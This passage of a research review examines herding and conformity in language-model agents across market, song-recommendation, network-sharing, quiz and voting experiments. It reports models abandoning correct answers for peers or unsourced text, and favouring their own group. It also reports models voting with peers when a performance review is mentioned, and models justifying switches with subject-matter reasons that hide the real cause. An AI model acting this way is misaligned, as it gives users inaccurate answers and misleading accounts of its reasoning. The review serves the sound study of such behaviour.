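Most of the models' choices are consistent with valuing the asset from their own signal alone, at 70 if it was good and 30 if it was bad. At a price of 50, a trader who does this buys on a good signal and sells on a bad one. When one purchase raises the price to 70, the trader has no reason to buy on a good signal and does nothing, but still sells on a bad one. When a second purchase raises the price to 84, the trader sells on either signal, against the trend. A trader who ignores the earlier trades can therefore look independent, cautious or contrarian depending on the price.

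This also explains why the models seemed much more consistent when news was uncertain. The price moved so slowly that it passed 70 only once purchases outnumbered sales by six. Until then, a trader who ignored the history would keep following their signal. The rise from 61% to 97% is therefore weak evidence that the models understood the second version of the game.

The models' explanations support this reading. In one session with uncertain news, there had been three more purchases than sales, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 chose to buy on a good signal, valuing the asset at 70, and to sell on a bad one, valuing it at 30. The correct values, which take the earlier trades into account, were 96 and 83. By Claude's valuation, selling on a bad signal would earn 32 lire, but the sale had an expected loss of about 21 lire.

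Hansen and Lee asked Claude 3.7 to classify all the models' explanations. Nearly two-thirds based the asset's value on the signal alone, and when news was uncertain, fewer than one in ten mentioned the trend or the trading history. A model's explanation does not necessarily describe how it reached its choice, but here the explanations closely match the choices. The exception is Llama 3, which rarely calculated a value from its signal and mentioned the history more often than the others. It seems to have bought on good signals and sold on bad ones at almost any price, a rule that works perfectly when news is certain but loses money when it is uncertain.

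Hansen and Lee therefore conclude that the models rely too heavily on private information, even though the two researchers label signal-following "rational". When news was uncertain, herding would have been more profitable in 37% of the models' decisions, but the models never herded. A third version, with the price fixed at 50, provides even clearer evidence. Fixing the price makes the market similar to the urn game again, so two earlier purchases outweigh one bad signal. The models still followed their signals in more than 99% of decisions, although herding was the better choice in 38%.

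That is hard to reconcile with the diagnosis and investment experiments, in which models usually chose the option that the combined evidence favoured. Claude 3.7 took part in both studies, so the choice of models can't be the whole explanation. One difference is that the earlier prompts stated how often each colleague was right, while in the market a model had to infer that a purchase probably meant a good signal. The price lag was also easy to miss, since the prompt described it only in one sentence, which said that the market maker would treat most trades as noise.

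The format may have contributed as well. Asking what an agent would do on a good signal and then on a bad one suggests that the answers should differ. Each prompt also repeated the agent's own earlier choices and reasons. In the first round, when there is no history, 70 and 30 are the correct values, and an agent that sees its own calculation again in later rounds may copy it. Hansen and Lee did not test either possibility. Removing the agent's earlier explanations from the prompt would be a simple first test.

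### Guidance, incentives and colours

Investment firms would probably adapt a model to make money, so Hansen and Lee also ran a version with guidance on the most profitable choice. Whenever their program calculated that herding was optimal, they instructed the agent to follow the herd and buy or sell regardless of its signal. With this guidance, the models herded profitably in 47% of decisions when news was uncertain. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 did so in 75%, Claude 3.7 in 40%, and Nova Pro never did.

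These results show that most of the models could follow an instruction to herd, but they don't show that the models could work out when to herd. Describing the agent in the prompt as a professional trader, or as a rational agent using all available information to maximise its payoff, had almost no effect, and the models still followed their signals at least 94% of the time under uncertain news. Making the lira worthless or worth a million pounds also changed little.

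The guided version also seems to contain a mistake. Hansen and Lee report that for three of the four models, herding was optimal in 87.5% of decisions, which is every round except the first. By their own formulas, it can't be optimal in the second round either, because herding requires a lead of two and at most one trade has taken place, so the share can't exceed 75%. Either the prompt sometimes recommended herding when it should not have, or the count is wrong. The reported rise in average expected profit, from 3.8 to 15 lire, is therefore doubtful. The rise is probably overstated anyway, because the formula treats every purchase as evidence of a good signal, even when the buyer was told to ignore the signal.

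Another variant changed only the names of the signals, which were originally white for good and blue for bad. Calling the good signal green and the bad one red made little difference. But when red meant good and green meant bad, signal-following fell from 99% to 51% under uncertain news, and from 55% to 20% under certain news. Claude 3.5 traded against its signal every time, as if green meant good. Llama 3 often made the same trade on both signals. Claude 3.7, the only one of the four models in an extended reasoning mode, was unaffected when news was uncertain and did no worse than before when it was certain.

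Claude 3.5 followed a convention over its private information here, even though the prompt clearly stated what each colour meant. It had learned this convention about colours from text rather than from the other traders. A high rate of signal-following therefore depends on the model reading its signal correctly, which an experiment with neutral labels does not test.

### From trading to teamwork

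Hansen and Lee suggest that AI traders could make bubbles less likely, because trades based on private signals keep adding information to the price. In the 2026 draft, they simulated 100 trades in a market with uncertain news, using the choice frequencies from the experiments. The median gap between the final price and the true value was 0.19 for the default models, 0.37 for people and 0.04 for the guided models. But the largest gap in 1,000 runs was under 5 for the default models and almost 100 for the guided ones, whose cascades sometimes started from wrong signals. Ignoring the other traders cost each model money but prevented the largest pricing errors.

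This protection depends on the signals being independent. Real traders often read the same news, and if they use the same model to interpret it, they may all receive the same wrong signal. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, a 2026 workshop paper, varied how many documents trading agents had in common and found that shared documents can produce herding without any communication. This kind of herding is closer to following a shared signal than to deferring to other traders. Correlated trading is not always harmful, however. In the simulations in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), replacing random traders with language models brought prices closer to the true value when the models shared accurate information.

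Other simulations have produced bubbles, and models herd more than people do when recommending songs whose popularity counts are visible. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, discusses the Federal Reserve result alongside market simulations with correlated trading and notes that nobody has tested which behaviour dominates in live markets.

The market also differs from a cooperative game because each trader profits only when the price is wrong and earns nothing for matching others or helping the group. The experiment therefore can't show how a model would respond to a payoff for coordinating, or whether it would give up its own evidence to please a partner. The difficulty of inferring what others know from what they do does carry over to cooperative games. When the news was certain, a trader could safely skip this inference because the market maker had already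 made it and set the price accordingly. Teams rarely have anything like a price. If one partner searches a room and then walks straight past it, the other has to infer that the room is empty, and an agent that considers only its own evidence will search it again.

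## Song recommendations with and without visible counts

In the simulated market, a trader had to work out what each purchase revealed. Many websites instead show users how often people have chosen each item, and joining the majority there doesn't get more expensive as the majority grows. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built one such website, Music Lab, to measure what social influence contributes to a hit song. More than 14,000 people, mostly under 25, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The site randomly assigned each visitor to one of several "worlds", which all started with zero downloads and developed separately. Visitors to the independent world couldn't see other people's choices. In eight other worlds, visitors saw how often earlier visitors to the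 same world had downloaded each song. The first experiment arranged the songs randomly in a grid, and the second listed them with the most downloaded at the top.

Visible counts made success more unequal and less predictable, especially in the sorted list. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, later concluded that the counts affected which songs people listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Their evidence is partly indirect, since it includes a simulation that assumes this and closely reproduces the original results.

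### One agent's turn

In October 2026, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues at Cornell and Stanford published a version for language models, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They used a music generator to write 48 new songs, so that models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The agents received only titles and lyrics.

Each agent takes one turn. It receives a prompt with an age, a gender, a country, two favourite genres and the 48 titles, and must pick exactly four songs whose lyrics it wants to read. In a second prompt, it receives those lyrics, about 150 words per song, and must say whether it would recommend each song to others. Every "yes" adds one to that song's count before the next agent's turn. The agent's private information is its own reading of the titles and lyrics, and its social information is the counts.

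In the independent world, 1,440 agents see the titles in random order without counts. Under weak influence, agents see the counts in both prompts, but the titles still appear in random order. Under strong influence, the most recommended titles also come first, and the prompt states this order. Each of these two conditions has eight worlds of 720 agents. Including the independent world, there are 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all.

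Each world contained copies of one of 13 models. Five were reasoning models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano. The others were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-Next 80B and three sizes of Gemma 3 (4B, 12B and 27B). Newer models have since outperformed all of them.

### Divergence and unpredictability

Both of the main measures start from a song's share of all the recommendations in its world. Divergence shows how far the shares in an influence world, *p*(*i*), have moved from those in the independent world, *q*(*i*):

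divergence = sum over songs of *p*(*i*) × ln(*p*(*i*) / *q*(*i*)).

Suppose there are only three songs, with independent shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. If an influence world ends with 20%, 30% and 50%, its divergence is 0.2 × ln 0.4 + 0.3 × ln 1 + 0.5 × ln 2.5 ≈ 0.27. A world that reproduced the independent shares would score zero. (Hashemi and colleagues add half a recommendation to every song's count first, because the formula breaks down if a song has none.)

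Unpredictability shows how much the influence worlds differ from one another. It is the absolute difference in a song's share between two worlds, averaged over all songs and all 28 pairs of worlds:

unpredictability = average of |*p*ⱼ(*i*) − *p*ₖ(*i*)|.

If three songs ended with shares of 20%, 30% and 50% in one world and 50%, 30% and 20% in another, the unpredictability of the two worlds would be (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.2. If all eight worlds had moved to the same new shares, they would diverge from the independent world, but their unpredictability would be zero. To measure how much variation arises by chance, the researchers split the independent world into random halves and compared them.

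The raw numbers are tiny because there are 48 songs. Multiplying them by 24 gives the percentage of recommendations that would have to go to different songs for two worlds to match, which is about 7% for the models' independent halves.

### How far people and models moved

All 13 models diverged from their independent baselines under both kinds of influence. Their average divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Non-reasoning models diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times under strong influence. In the sorted list, GPT-5's divergence was close to the human level, while Gemma 3 4B's was more than eight times that level.

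The table also includes simple calculations from the reported averages. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when all songs have equal shares to nearly 1 when a single song has the entire share.

| Measure | People | Reasoning models | Non-reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence, weak influence (people = 1) | 1 | about 5 | about 12 |
| Divergence, strong influence (people = 1) | 1 | about 1.7 | about 5.4 |
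| Recommendations that differ between two worlds, strong influence | 30% | 37% | 70% |
| Rise in Gini coefficient, strong influence | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Correlation of shares with the independent world, strong influence | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.34 |

The non-reasoning models herded more than people did on every measure. It is much less clear whether the reasoning models did. In the sorted list, the inequality of their choices rose less from its baseline than it did for people, and their choices stayed better correlated with what they chose alone. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were also slightly more predictable than people in that list. But under weak influence, all 13 models were less predictable than people.

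Early choices often predicted later ones better than independent choices did. For Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the shares among the first 30 agents correlated at 0.998 with the shares among later agents, compared with 0.12 for the independent shares. The first 30 agents were also the better predictor for every other model in the sorted list. For people, the first 30 visitors were the better predictor only in the sorted list. In the random grid, their correlation with later downloads was 0.32, compared with 0.74 for the independent world.

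More capable models herded less. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between divergence and a general capability index was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. Reasoning models scored much higher on this index, so the effects of reasoning and capability are hard to separate. But DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, diverged less in the sorted list than Claude Haiku 4.5 despite its lower score (19 against 24), so reasoning seems to help beyond general capability. It isn't sufficient, though. Four of the five reasoning models diverged less than every non-reasoning model, but GPT-5 nano, which has the same score as DeepSeek-R1, did not. If the trend continues, current models should herd less on this task, as Hashemi and colleagues expect.

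### How much the human comparison can bear

The finding that visible counts change which songs models choose is solid. Each model has its own independent baseline, and under weak influence the order of the titles can't favour any song. The comparison with people is much weaker, and Hashemi and colleagues treat it only as a qualitative benchmark.

Some of the ninefold and fourfold gaps in divergence may reflect how concentrated the models' recommendations were to begin with. Without any social information, their average Gini coefficient was 0.45, compared with 0.19 for people, so more songs must have started with almost no recommendations. Such songs add a lot to divergence if they become popular. A song that rises from 1% to 10% adds 0.23 to the total, but one that rises from 0.1% to 10% adds 0.46. Unpredictability doesn't have this problem, and on that measure the non-reasoning models scored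 a little over twice as high as people and the reasoning models only modestly higher.

The tasks also differed, since people downloaded songs for themselves and agents decided what to recommend to others. Earlier recommendations are better evidence of a song's general appeal than of whether one particular listener will like it. Agents also earned no payoff and no song was the correct choice, so the experiment can show that agents moved away from what they would have chosen alone, but not that this was a mistake.

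Counts also affected which lyrics an agent read. An agent that must pick four songs from 48 titles knows little about them, so a song that many earlier readers recommended is a sensible one to try. But a song that nobody picks can't gain recommendations, however good it is. When agents could read 12 songs instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, while unpredictability fell only from 0.0239 to 0.0201. The limit of four was meant to match Music Lab, where people listened to between three and four songs on average, although the median visitor listened to one song and downloaded none.

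Hashemi and colleagues say that, after reading the songs, agents also judged the popular ones more favourably, but they don't report separate results for the two steps. Showing the counts in only one of the two prompts would reveal whether popularity changes the models' judgement of a song they have already examined, which it didn't do for Krumme and colleagues' listeners.

List position probably made people look more susceptible to the counts than they were. In the independent worlds, where the order was random, people strongly favoured songs near the top of the list, while most models chose almost evenly from all positions. Sorting the songs by popularity therefore gave people a second reason to choose popular ones. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) reviews later experiments of this kind, including one in which position had twice the effect of social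 influence and one that found no effect of social influence. The effect of position could explain why the gap between models and people was much wider under weak influence, where position did not favour popular songs.

The experiment also lacks a control for the effect of the numbers themselves. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* found that repeating a wrong answer had a large effect on models even without mention of peers, and a large number beside a song title might influence a model's choice in a similar way. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned popularity in all of its written reasoning, so it at least interpreted the numbers as popularity counts. A simple test for the other models would be to present the same numbers as something irrelevant, such as catalogue codes.

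### Whether cascades correct themselves

A cascade corrects itself if later choices move back towards what people or agents would choose alone. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) explains when this happens. An inferior song keeps its lead only if later visitors choose it at least as often as earlier ones did. Suppose that 15% of visitors would prefer song A to song B on their own, but by chance 95% of the first visitors choose A. If the next visitors settle halfway between their own taste and the crowd's, 55% of them choose A. A's overall share falls, so the visitors after them see a weaker signal and choose it even less often.

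However, correction can be very slow. Let *w* be the weight that visitors give to A's current share, with the rest going to their own taste. After *n* visitors, the excess of A's share over 15% is proportional to *n* to the power *w* − 1. Between the 30th visitor and the 720th, the excess shrinks by 80% if *w* is 0.5, but by only 27% if *w* is 0.9. A cascade that is still going after 720 turns may therefore be permanent or may need more time to fade, and Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which from their worlds.

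Van de Rijt split each Music Lab world into an earlier and a later half and compared the ranking of songs in each half with the independent ranking. The later half was closer in 15 of the 16 worlds. On average, the rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 with the random grid and from 0.58 to 0.66 with the sorted list. With language models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. There was little to correct for models such as GPT-5, whose choices stayed close to its baseline throughout. This explanation does not apply to Gemma 3 4B, because its later agents mostly copied the first few.

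The difference may arise because people decide whether to download a song after listening to it. If they try a popular song but download it only when they like it, a bad song's share of downloads gradually falls. *Self-correcting Information Cascades* found something similar in the urn game, where players who trusted their own draws broke wrong cascades. If models judge a song more favorably because it is popular, they lack this correction.

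Salganik and Watts tested human correction more severely in *Leading the Herd Astray*, an experiment with 12,207 people. Partway through, they inverted the counts, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But when van de Rijt looked at the 20 pairs in which the swap had favoured the worse song, the better song had regained popularity in every pair. The two results are compatible, since a false count can lead to many extra downloads even if its effect fades. Inverting the counts would be a good test for models too, because it doesn't depend on which songs happen to get an early lead.

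Borghesi and Bouchaud are less optimistic about people in *Of Songs and Men*. In their model, imitation has a critical strength. Below it, differences between worlds vanish as the population grows, and above it, early accidents decide the winners however many people take part. The fitted strength was well below critical for the random grid (0.17 against 0.29) but right at it for the sorted list (0.30). People in the sorted list may therefore have been close to the point where cascades stop correcting themselves. The non-reasoning models, whose outcomes were more than twice as unpredictable, could well be past it.

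### Predicting a cascade from one agent

Running thousands of agents to find out whether they will herd takes a lot of computation. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tried to predict cascades by testing a single agent first. They simulated social networks of 1,000 agents, all running Mistral 7B, a small, outdated open model. A few agents start by sharing one of four short political posts. The other agents are prompted to act as users who try to maximise engagement, and are told how many of the accounts they follow support the post. Each agent answers yes or no, then decides again, with no memory of its earlier decisions, whenever more of its contacts share the post.

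Baumann and Starnini asked the model 200 times for each combination of *m* sharing contacts out of *k*, which gave them the probability *f*(*m*, *k*) of a "yes". Because an agent gets a new chance with every additional sharer, its probability of having shared by the time *m* contacts have done so is

1 − (1 − *f*(1, *k*)) × (1 − *f*(2, *k*)) × … × (1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)).

For example, an agent might say yes 20% of the time when one contact has shared a post and 50% of the time when two have. The chance that it has shared the post after both steps is then 60% (1 − 0.8 × 0.5). The researchers put these probabilities into standard equations for how a cascade spreads through a network. The predictions closely matched the full simulations, including how many initial sharers it took for a post to reach most of the network. One post, about defunding the police, spread slightly earlier than predicted.

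This success is not very surprising, because the agents know only the post, *m* and *k*, so the measured probabilities describe their behaviour almost completely. The prediction fails easily when the measurement leaves something out, which is the more useful result. An agent with two sharing contacts out of ten shared the post at most 1% of the time, but an agent with 20 out of 100 shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. A rule based only on the fraction of sharing contacts would make the same prediction in both cases.

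When Baumann and Starnini averaged the response over agents with different numbers of contacts, their predictions of cascade size were off by 14 percentage points on average. This error disappears if all agents have the same number of contacts and grows as those numbers become more unequal. Predictions based on the response from one large group were usually even worse. When the researchers applied that response to the fraction of sharing contacts, they predicted that every post would spread throughout every network from the smallest starting group, 0.5% of agents, but they predicted almost no spread when they used the number of sharing contacts instead.

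No general correction can fix the error from averaging, because its direction depends on the post. Averaging usually predicted too much spread, but it predicted too little for a post about gun rights on a sparse network. Agents shared that post 82% of the time when one of their three contacts had shared it. The average curve predicted 45%, so it failed to predict a cascade that grew from 1.6% of agents to 73%.

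Measuring the response properly took about two million queries per post, even for agents this simple. Agents with memory, distinct personas or knowledge of who shared the post would require more queries. The song agents had personas and saw 48 counts at once, so predicting which songs would win in their worlds would take far more measurements.

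## Quiz questions after peers agree on a wrong answer

A quiz question has a right answer, unlike a choice between songs, so researchers can count how often peers lead an agent to abandon it. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (September 2026) measured this in 12 open-weight models (models anyone can download), four each from Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

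Each model first answered a question alone. If its answer was right, the researchers asked the same question in a new conversation, with a list of seven participants' answers. All seven gave the letter of the same wrong option, without reasons. The nine sets of questions covered science, logic puzzles and a text version of Asch's line task, with the lines drawn as rows of equals signs. On average, the models switched to the peers' answer on 13.3% of the questions they had answered correctly alone, compared with a rate of about 32% in Asch's 1951 work.

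Many studies of this kind follow *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, January 2025), which introduced the BenchForm benchmark. Weng and colleagues gave 11 models, all from 2024 or earlier, 3,299 reasoning questions along with the answers of six peers. When the peers were wrong, the largest model in each of five series abandoned between 10% (Llama 3.1 405B) and 40% (Gemma 2 27B) of its correct answers. In another condition, the peers answered earlier questions wrongly and the last one correctly, and these five models abandoned 47% of their correct answers. Weng and colleagues count this as conformity too, but a model that answers wrongly after its peers answer correctly is not following them, so BenchForm's highest "conformity rates" mostly measure misplaced distrust.

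### Size, difficulty and reasoning

In the 2026 study, larger models generally conformed less. Models with 27 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) conformed 7% of the time, compared with 10% for those with 7 to 14 billion and 28% for those with 3 or 4 billion. The 28% figure averages only two models, one of which, Llama 3.2 3B, was an outlier at 40.8% over all nine tasks. No other model exceeded 16.9%. Across the 12 models, the correlation between size and conformity was not statistically significant.

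The researchers conclude that size matters because larger models can solve more of the questions. That is plausible but hard to establish from 12 models, because size and the ability to solve the questions were almost perfectly correlated (0.95), and neither significantly predicted a model's average conformity. The evidence on difficulty is better, because each model conformed most on the tasks that the other 11 models found hardest.

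Part of this effect probably comes from lucky guesses. On the line task, the two smallest models picked the right line out of three 48% of the time. A model that could solve 22% of the problems and guessed on the rest would get the same score (0.22 + 0.78/3), and more than half of its correct answers would be guesses. When a model switches from a lucky guess to its peers' wrong answer, the conformity rate counts this as giving up a correct judgement, but it is reasonable for a model that was only guessing to follow seven peers. All five models that conformed more than Asch's subjects on this task had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Models with at least 27 billion solved 96% of the line problems alone.

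The study can't show whether some model families conform more than others. It includes too few models of the same size from different families, and the researchers chose not to treat family as a separate factor.

Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering cut the average conformity rate from 13.3% to 6.7%. None of the 12 was a reasoning model, so the drop came from the instruction rather than from training. But *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* found that such an instruction also makes models less likely to accept a correct consensus.

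### One ally is not enough

With one correct peer among the seven, the models' average conformity was 14.1%, about the same as with none, whereas Asch's subjects became far more independent when one other person gave the right answer. The next table shows what happened as the researchers replaced more of the wrong peers with correct ones. It covers the eight tasks with results for every number of correct peers.

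| Correct peers out of seven | 3–4 billion parameters | 7–14 billion | 27–72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

*LLMs Trust Their Own* presents the effect of a single ally as a protection that people have and models lack. But an agent that only counts votes would still see a large majority, since one ally cuts its lead only from seven to five. People's stronger response is hard to explain as counting, and it makes more sense if an ally relieves the discomfort of standing alone. The models' weaker response is therefore mild evidence that they feel no such discomfort, or at least that nothing in them works like it. However, counting does not explain why five of the models, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer, conformed more with one ally than with none.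 For Qwen2.5 7B, the increase was almost ten percentage points.

### Peers of the model's own kind

The peers in these prompts were identified only by number. In other versions, a sentence assigned the model to a group, and each peer's answer had a group label. One pair of groups, Blue and Green, was arbitrary. In the other pairs, the model was assigned to a group it really belonged to, either AI assistants (with humans as the other group) or its own model family (with GPT models as the other group).

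| Label on the seven wrong peers | Conformity | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Model's own colour | 16.4% | 8.0% |
| Other colour | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| AI assistant | 17.4% | 8.1% |
| Human | 11.8% | 7.4% |
| Model's own family | 16.4% | 8.1% |
| GPT | 6.9% | 4.7% |

On average, the models followed their own group more than twice as often as they followed the other group (16.7% against 7.6%). The pattern is much stronger in people. In the 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues that the researchers adapted, people conformed to their own group 58% of the time and to another group 8% of the time.

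The researchers say that reasoning removes the effect of the group, because the average rates for both groups are then close to the rate without labels. Reasoning did reduce the bias, but comparing the two groups directly is a better test, and it still shows a gap, 8.1% versus 5.6%, that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Conformity rose from 16.7% to 21.4% when the wrong majority came from the model's own group and the one correct peer came from the other group. If the models had ignored the outsider's answer, conformity would have stayed about the same. The rise suggests that they either treated that answer as a reason to avoid the option or paid more attention to the group labels once both groups appeared in the list.

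Irrelevant credentials had a similar effect. The models followed wrong peers 19.6% of the time when the prompt described those peers as safety-audited or safety-aligned, and 6.2% of the time when it described them as not audited or aligned. This version of the prompt did not mention the model's own status. A safety audit is little evidence that a system knows physics, but a model may still treat it as a general sign of quality.

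Such guesses about quality could also explain the preference for AI peers over humans. The human participants in the prompt had no stated expertise, and a model might reasonably treat an AI assistant as more likely than a random person to answer a science question correctly. A second experiment by Bajaj and Tiganj provides some support for this. The prompt reported that one human and one language model had given opposite answers. When a model changed its answer, it moved towards the human in 81% to 95% of cases if the human was an expert, but in 28% to 40% if the human was a friend. The models seem to rank experts above AI systems and AI systems above ordinary people.

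Their results for unanimous groups support the same conclusion, but the error rates overstate the peers' influence because they include questions the models would have got wrong anyway. The four models got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong when they answered alone, so nine language models giving a wrong answer raised the error rate by only about five percentage points, and nine experts raised it by about 25.

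The Blue and Green pair had the largest effect of the three pairs of groups, and a ranking by competence can't explain it. Nothing in the prompt suggested that Green participants knew less than Blue ones, and swapping the colours gave the same results. The researchers attribute the effect to human text, which contains many examples of people trusting insiders and doubting outsiders, a habit they say models reproduce. That seems the most likely explanation, but they didn't test it directly.

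### The same answer with no speaker

The labels show that the source of an answer matters, but not how often a model would switch if the answer had no source. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, from July 2026, measured this in six small, now outdated models: Qwen2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

A model answered a multiple-choice question, and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each option. They then added six lines of text to the same conversation, all supporting whichever wrong option the model had given the highest probability, and repeated the question. In the version without speakers, each line was just a statement that the answer was, for example, B, under a heading that described the lines only as text that had appeared before the model's final answer. In other versions, the same answer came from numbered people,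 from named people who spoke more naturally ("I'm fairly sure"), or from a panel of expert professors. The researchers also ran two controls that suggested no answer. In one, they asked the model to double-check, and in the other, they added six neutral reminders, such as to review the question carefully.

The researchers also ran versions in which all six lines gave the right answer, to see how often the models would correct a mistake.

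| What the model saw before answering again | Gave up a right answer when the lines were wrong | Corrected a wrong answer when the lines were right |
|---|---|---|
| Request to double-check (no answer given) | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| Six neutral reminders (no answer given) | 19.7% | 9.6% |
| Six lines without a speaker | 66.5% | 63.1% |
| Six numbered people | 57.4% | 55.5% |
| Six people with names | 66.8% | 63.4% |
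| Panel of six experts | 79.4% | 78.4% |

Adding numbered people to the bare text lowered the rate by nine points, and giving them names and a conversational tone returned it to its original level. Only the panel version clearly raised it. Most of that increase came from the sentence introducing the panel, since writing "Expert" in front of each line without it added only about two points on questions where the model had been less than 90% confident.

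The two columns of results also show that the models gave up their right answers about as often as their wrong ones. They were following the text with almost no regard for whether it was true.

Further controls test why the text is so persuasive. The models gave up 65.9% of their right answers even when each line was worded differently, so exact repetition is not the cause. The rate was still 60.7% when the lines backed a random wrong option instead of the most tempting one. It fell to 15.2% when the lines named an option that did not exist, such as E in a question with options A to D, so the effect depends largely on the lines naming a real option.

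The effect seems to carry over to questions without listed options, where two of the models gave up 75.4% of their right answers. But free-form answers are evidently much less stable to begin with, since a plain request to double-check led these models to give up about 49%. The bare text therefore added only 26 points, compared with 56 in the main experiment.

In another test on two models, the researchers kept the six lines and changed only a short description of where they came from. The models gave up 97% of their right answers with no description, 99% when the lines were said to come from a "retrieved reference" and 92% when they were said to come from "a person". The figure fell to 52% when the lines were described as an unrelated random string, so the models only partly took into account whether the text was supposed to be evidence.

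Repetition and the number of speakers also had different effects. For the same two models, a single line without a speaker overturned 92% of right answers, compared with 51% for one named speaker and 63% for six speakers. This is a problem for any system that treats the number of agreeing messages as a measure of support.

The models' explanations don't help detect the problem. When the researchers asked for a justification after a switch without speakers, the models gave reasons about the subject of the question in 95% of replies and mentioned having reconsidered in hardly any. They were also very sure of their new answers, assigning them an average probability of 92%.

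### What published conformity rates can show

The researchers recommend counting only the increase above the rate for bare text as social influence. By that measure, a benchmark conformity rate of 57% with numbered people shows no social influence, because the rate for bare text is higher.

The subtraction is too simple, however. It gives numbered people an influence of minus nine points, which makes little sense as an amount of social pressure. The bare text is probably not a neutral baseline, because a model could easily take an unsourced answer in the prompt for an answer key or a hint from the user. Attributing the answer to "Person 1" would then replace a fairly authoritative source with a weak one. The effect also varied by model. Compared with the bare text, numbered people raised the rate for Llama 3.1 8B (from 69% to 78%) and Gemma 2 9B (from 42% to 49%), but lowered it sharply for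 Qwen2.5 7B (from 92% to 61%).

The control is still essential. Rates from different studies are also hard to compare. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* and *LLMs Trust Their Own* both tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. In the first study, the models gave up 49% to 78% of their right answers when the peers were presented as numbered people. In the second, which used seven numbered participants, none of the three conformed more than 16.9% of the time.

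The two studies share several question sets, so the models did not face unfamiliar material. The choice of wrong option explains only a little of the gap, since when numbered people backed a random wrong option, the six models still abandoned an average of 48.7% of their right answers. It may matter more that one study repeated the question right after the model's own answer, while the other started a new conversation. People often repeat a question when the first answer was wrong, and text backing a different answer would strengthen the impression of a mistake. The peers in one study also wrote full sentences, while those in the other gave only a letter. Nobody has varied these details one at a time, but a conformity rate clearly depends on both the model and the prompt. A rate of 15% in one paper and 60% in another is therefore no evidence that the second paper's models are more conformist.

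Comparisons within one study are safer. In the experiment with Blue and Green, both versions showed the same seven wrong letters and only the label changed, so the gap between 16.4% and 4.2% must be a response to the label. The 13.3% average without labels lacks such a comparison, and some or all of it might remain if the same seven answers were shown without attributing them to participants. BenchForm's rates have the same weakness.

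### A vote with no right answer

In a quiz, a model may respond to a speaker because the speaker might know the answer, rather than because of social pressure. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) ruled out this explanation in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* by using a question with no right answer. In April 2026, they tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5, and Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), all of which now have successors.

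The prompt places the model in a meeting of 20 people who must vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The model privately prefers one fruit, for example the apple, but the few people it asked before the vote all preferred the banana. The conformity rate is the share of the model's votes that go to the peers' fruit, averaged over a version in which the model prefers the apple and one in which it prefers the banana.

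Bito and colleagues then changed one sentence at a time. The first change made the ballot either secret or named, with everyone able to see how the model voted in a named ballot. The second and third kept the named ballot. One stated that the vote would or would not count in the model's performance review, and the other that the model would or would not keep working with the same people. None of these sentences makes the banana a better choice, so an effect on the vote would indicate normative influence. For comparison, a fourth change stated that the peers had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting. This gives them relevant knowledge, so it should produce informational influence.

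| Statement in the prompt | Models that conformed more | Models that did not |
|---|---|---|
| The ballot is named | 4 of 6 | GPT-5.1, Llama 3.1 8B |
| The vote counts in a performance review | 5 of 6 | Llama 3.1 8B |
| The model will keep working with the group | 4 of 6 | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B |
| The peers have seen the room | 5 of 6 | Llama 3.1 8B |

None of these four statements affected Llama 3.1 8B, not even the one about the peers' extra knowledge. Llama 3.1 70B already voted with its peers every time on a named ballot, so adding a continuing relationship could not raise its rate of agreement. The named ballot had almost no effect on GPT-5.1, but the performance review had a strong one.

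Two more tests measured which speakers the models follow. In one, the prompt included a record of earlier meetings in which others had backed one speaker's proposals. Four of the six models agreed with that speaker about the fruit more often when they had this record. In the other, a new speaker wore a shirt of the same colour as the influential speaker's. Three models followed this new speaker more often than a speaker in a different colour, one did so less often, and two never followed either speaker. The shirt results are too mixed to support a firm conclusion.

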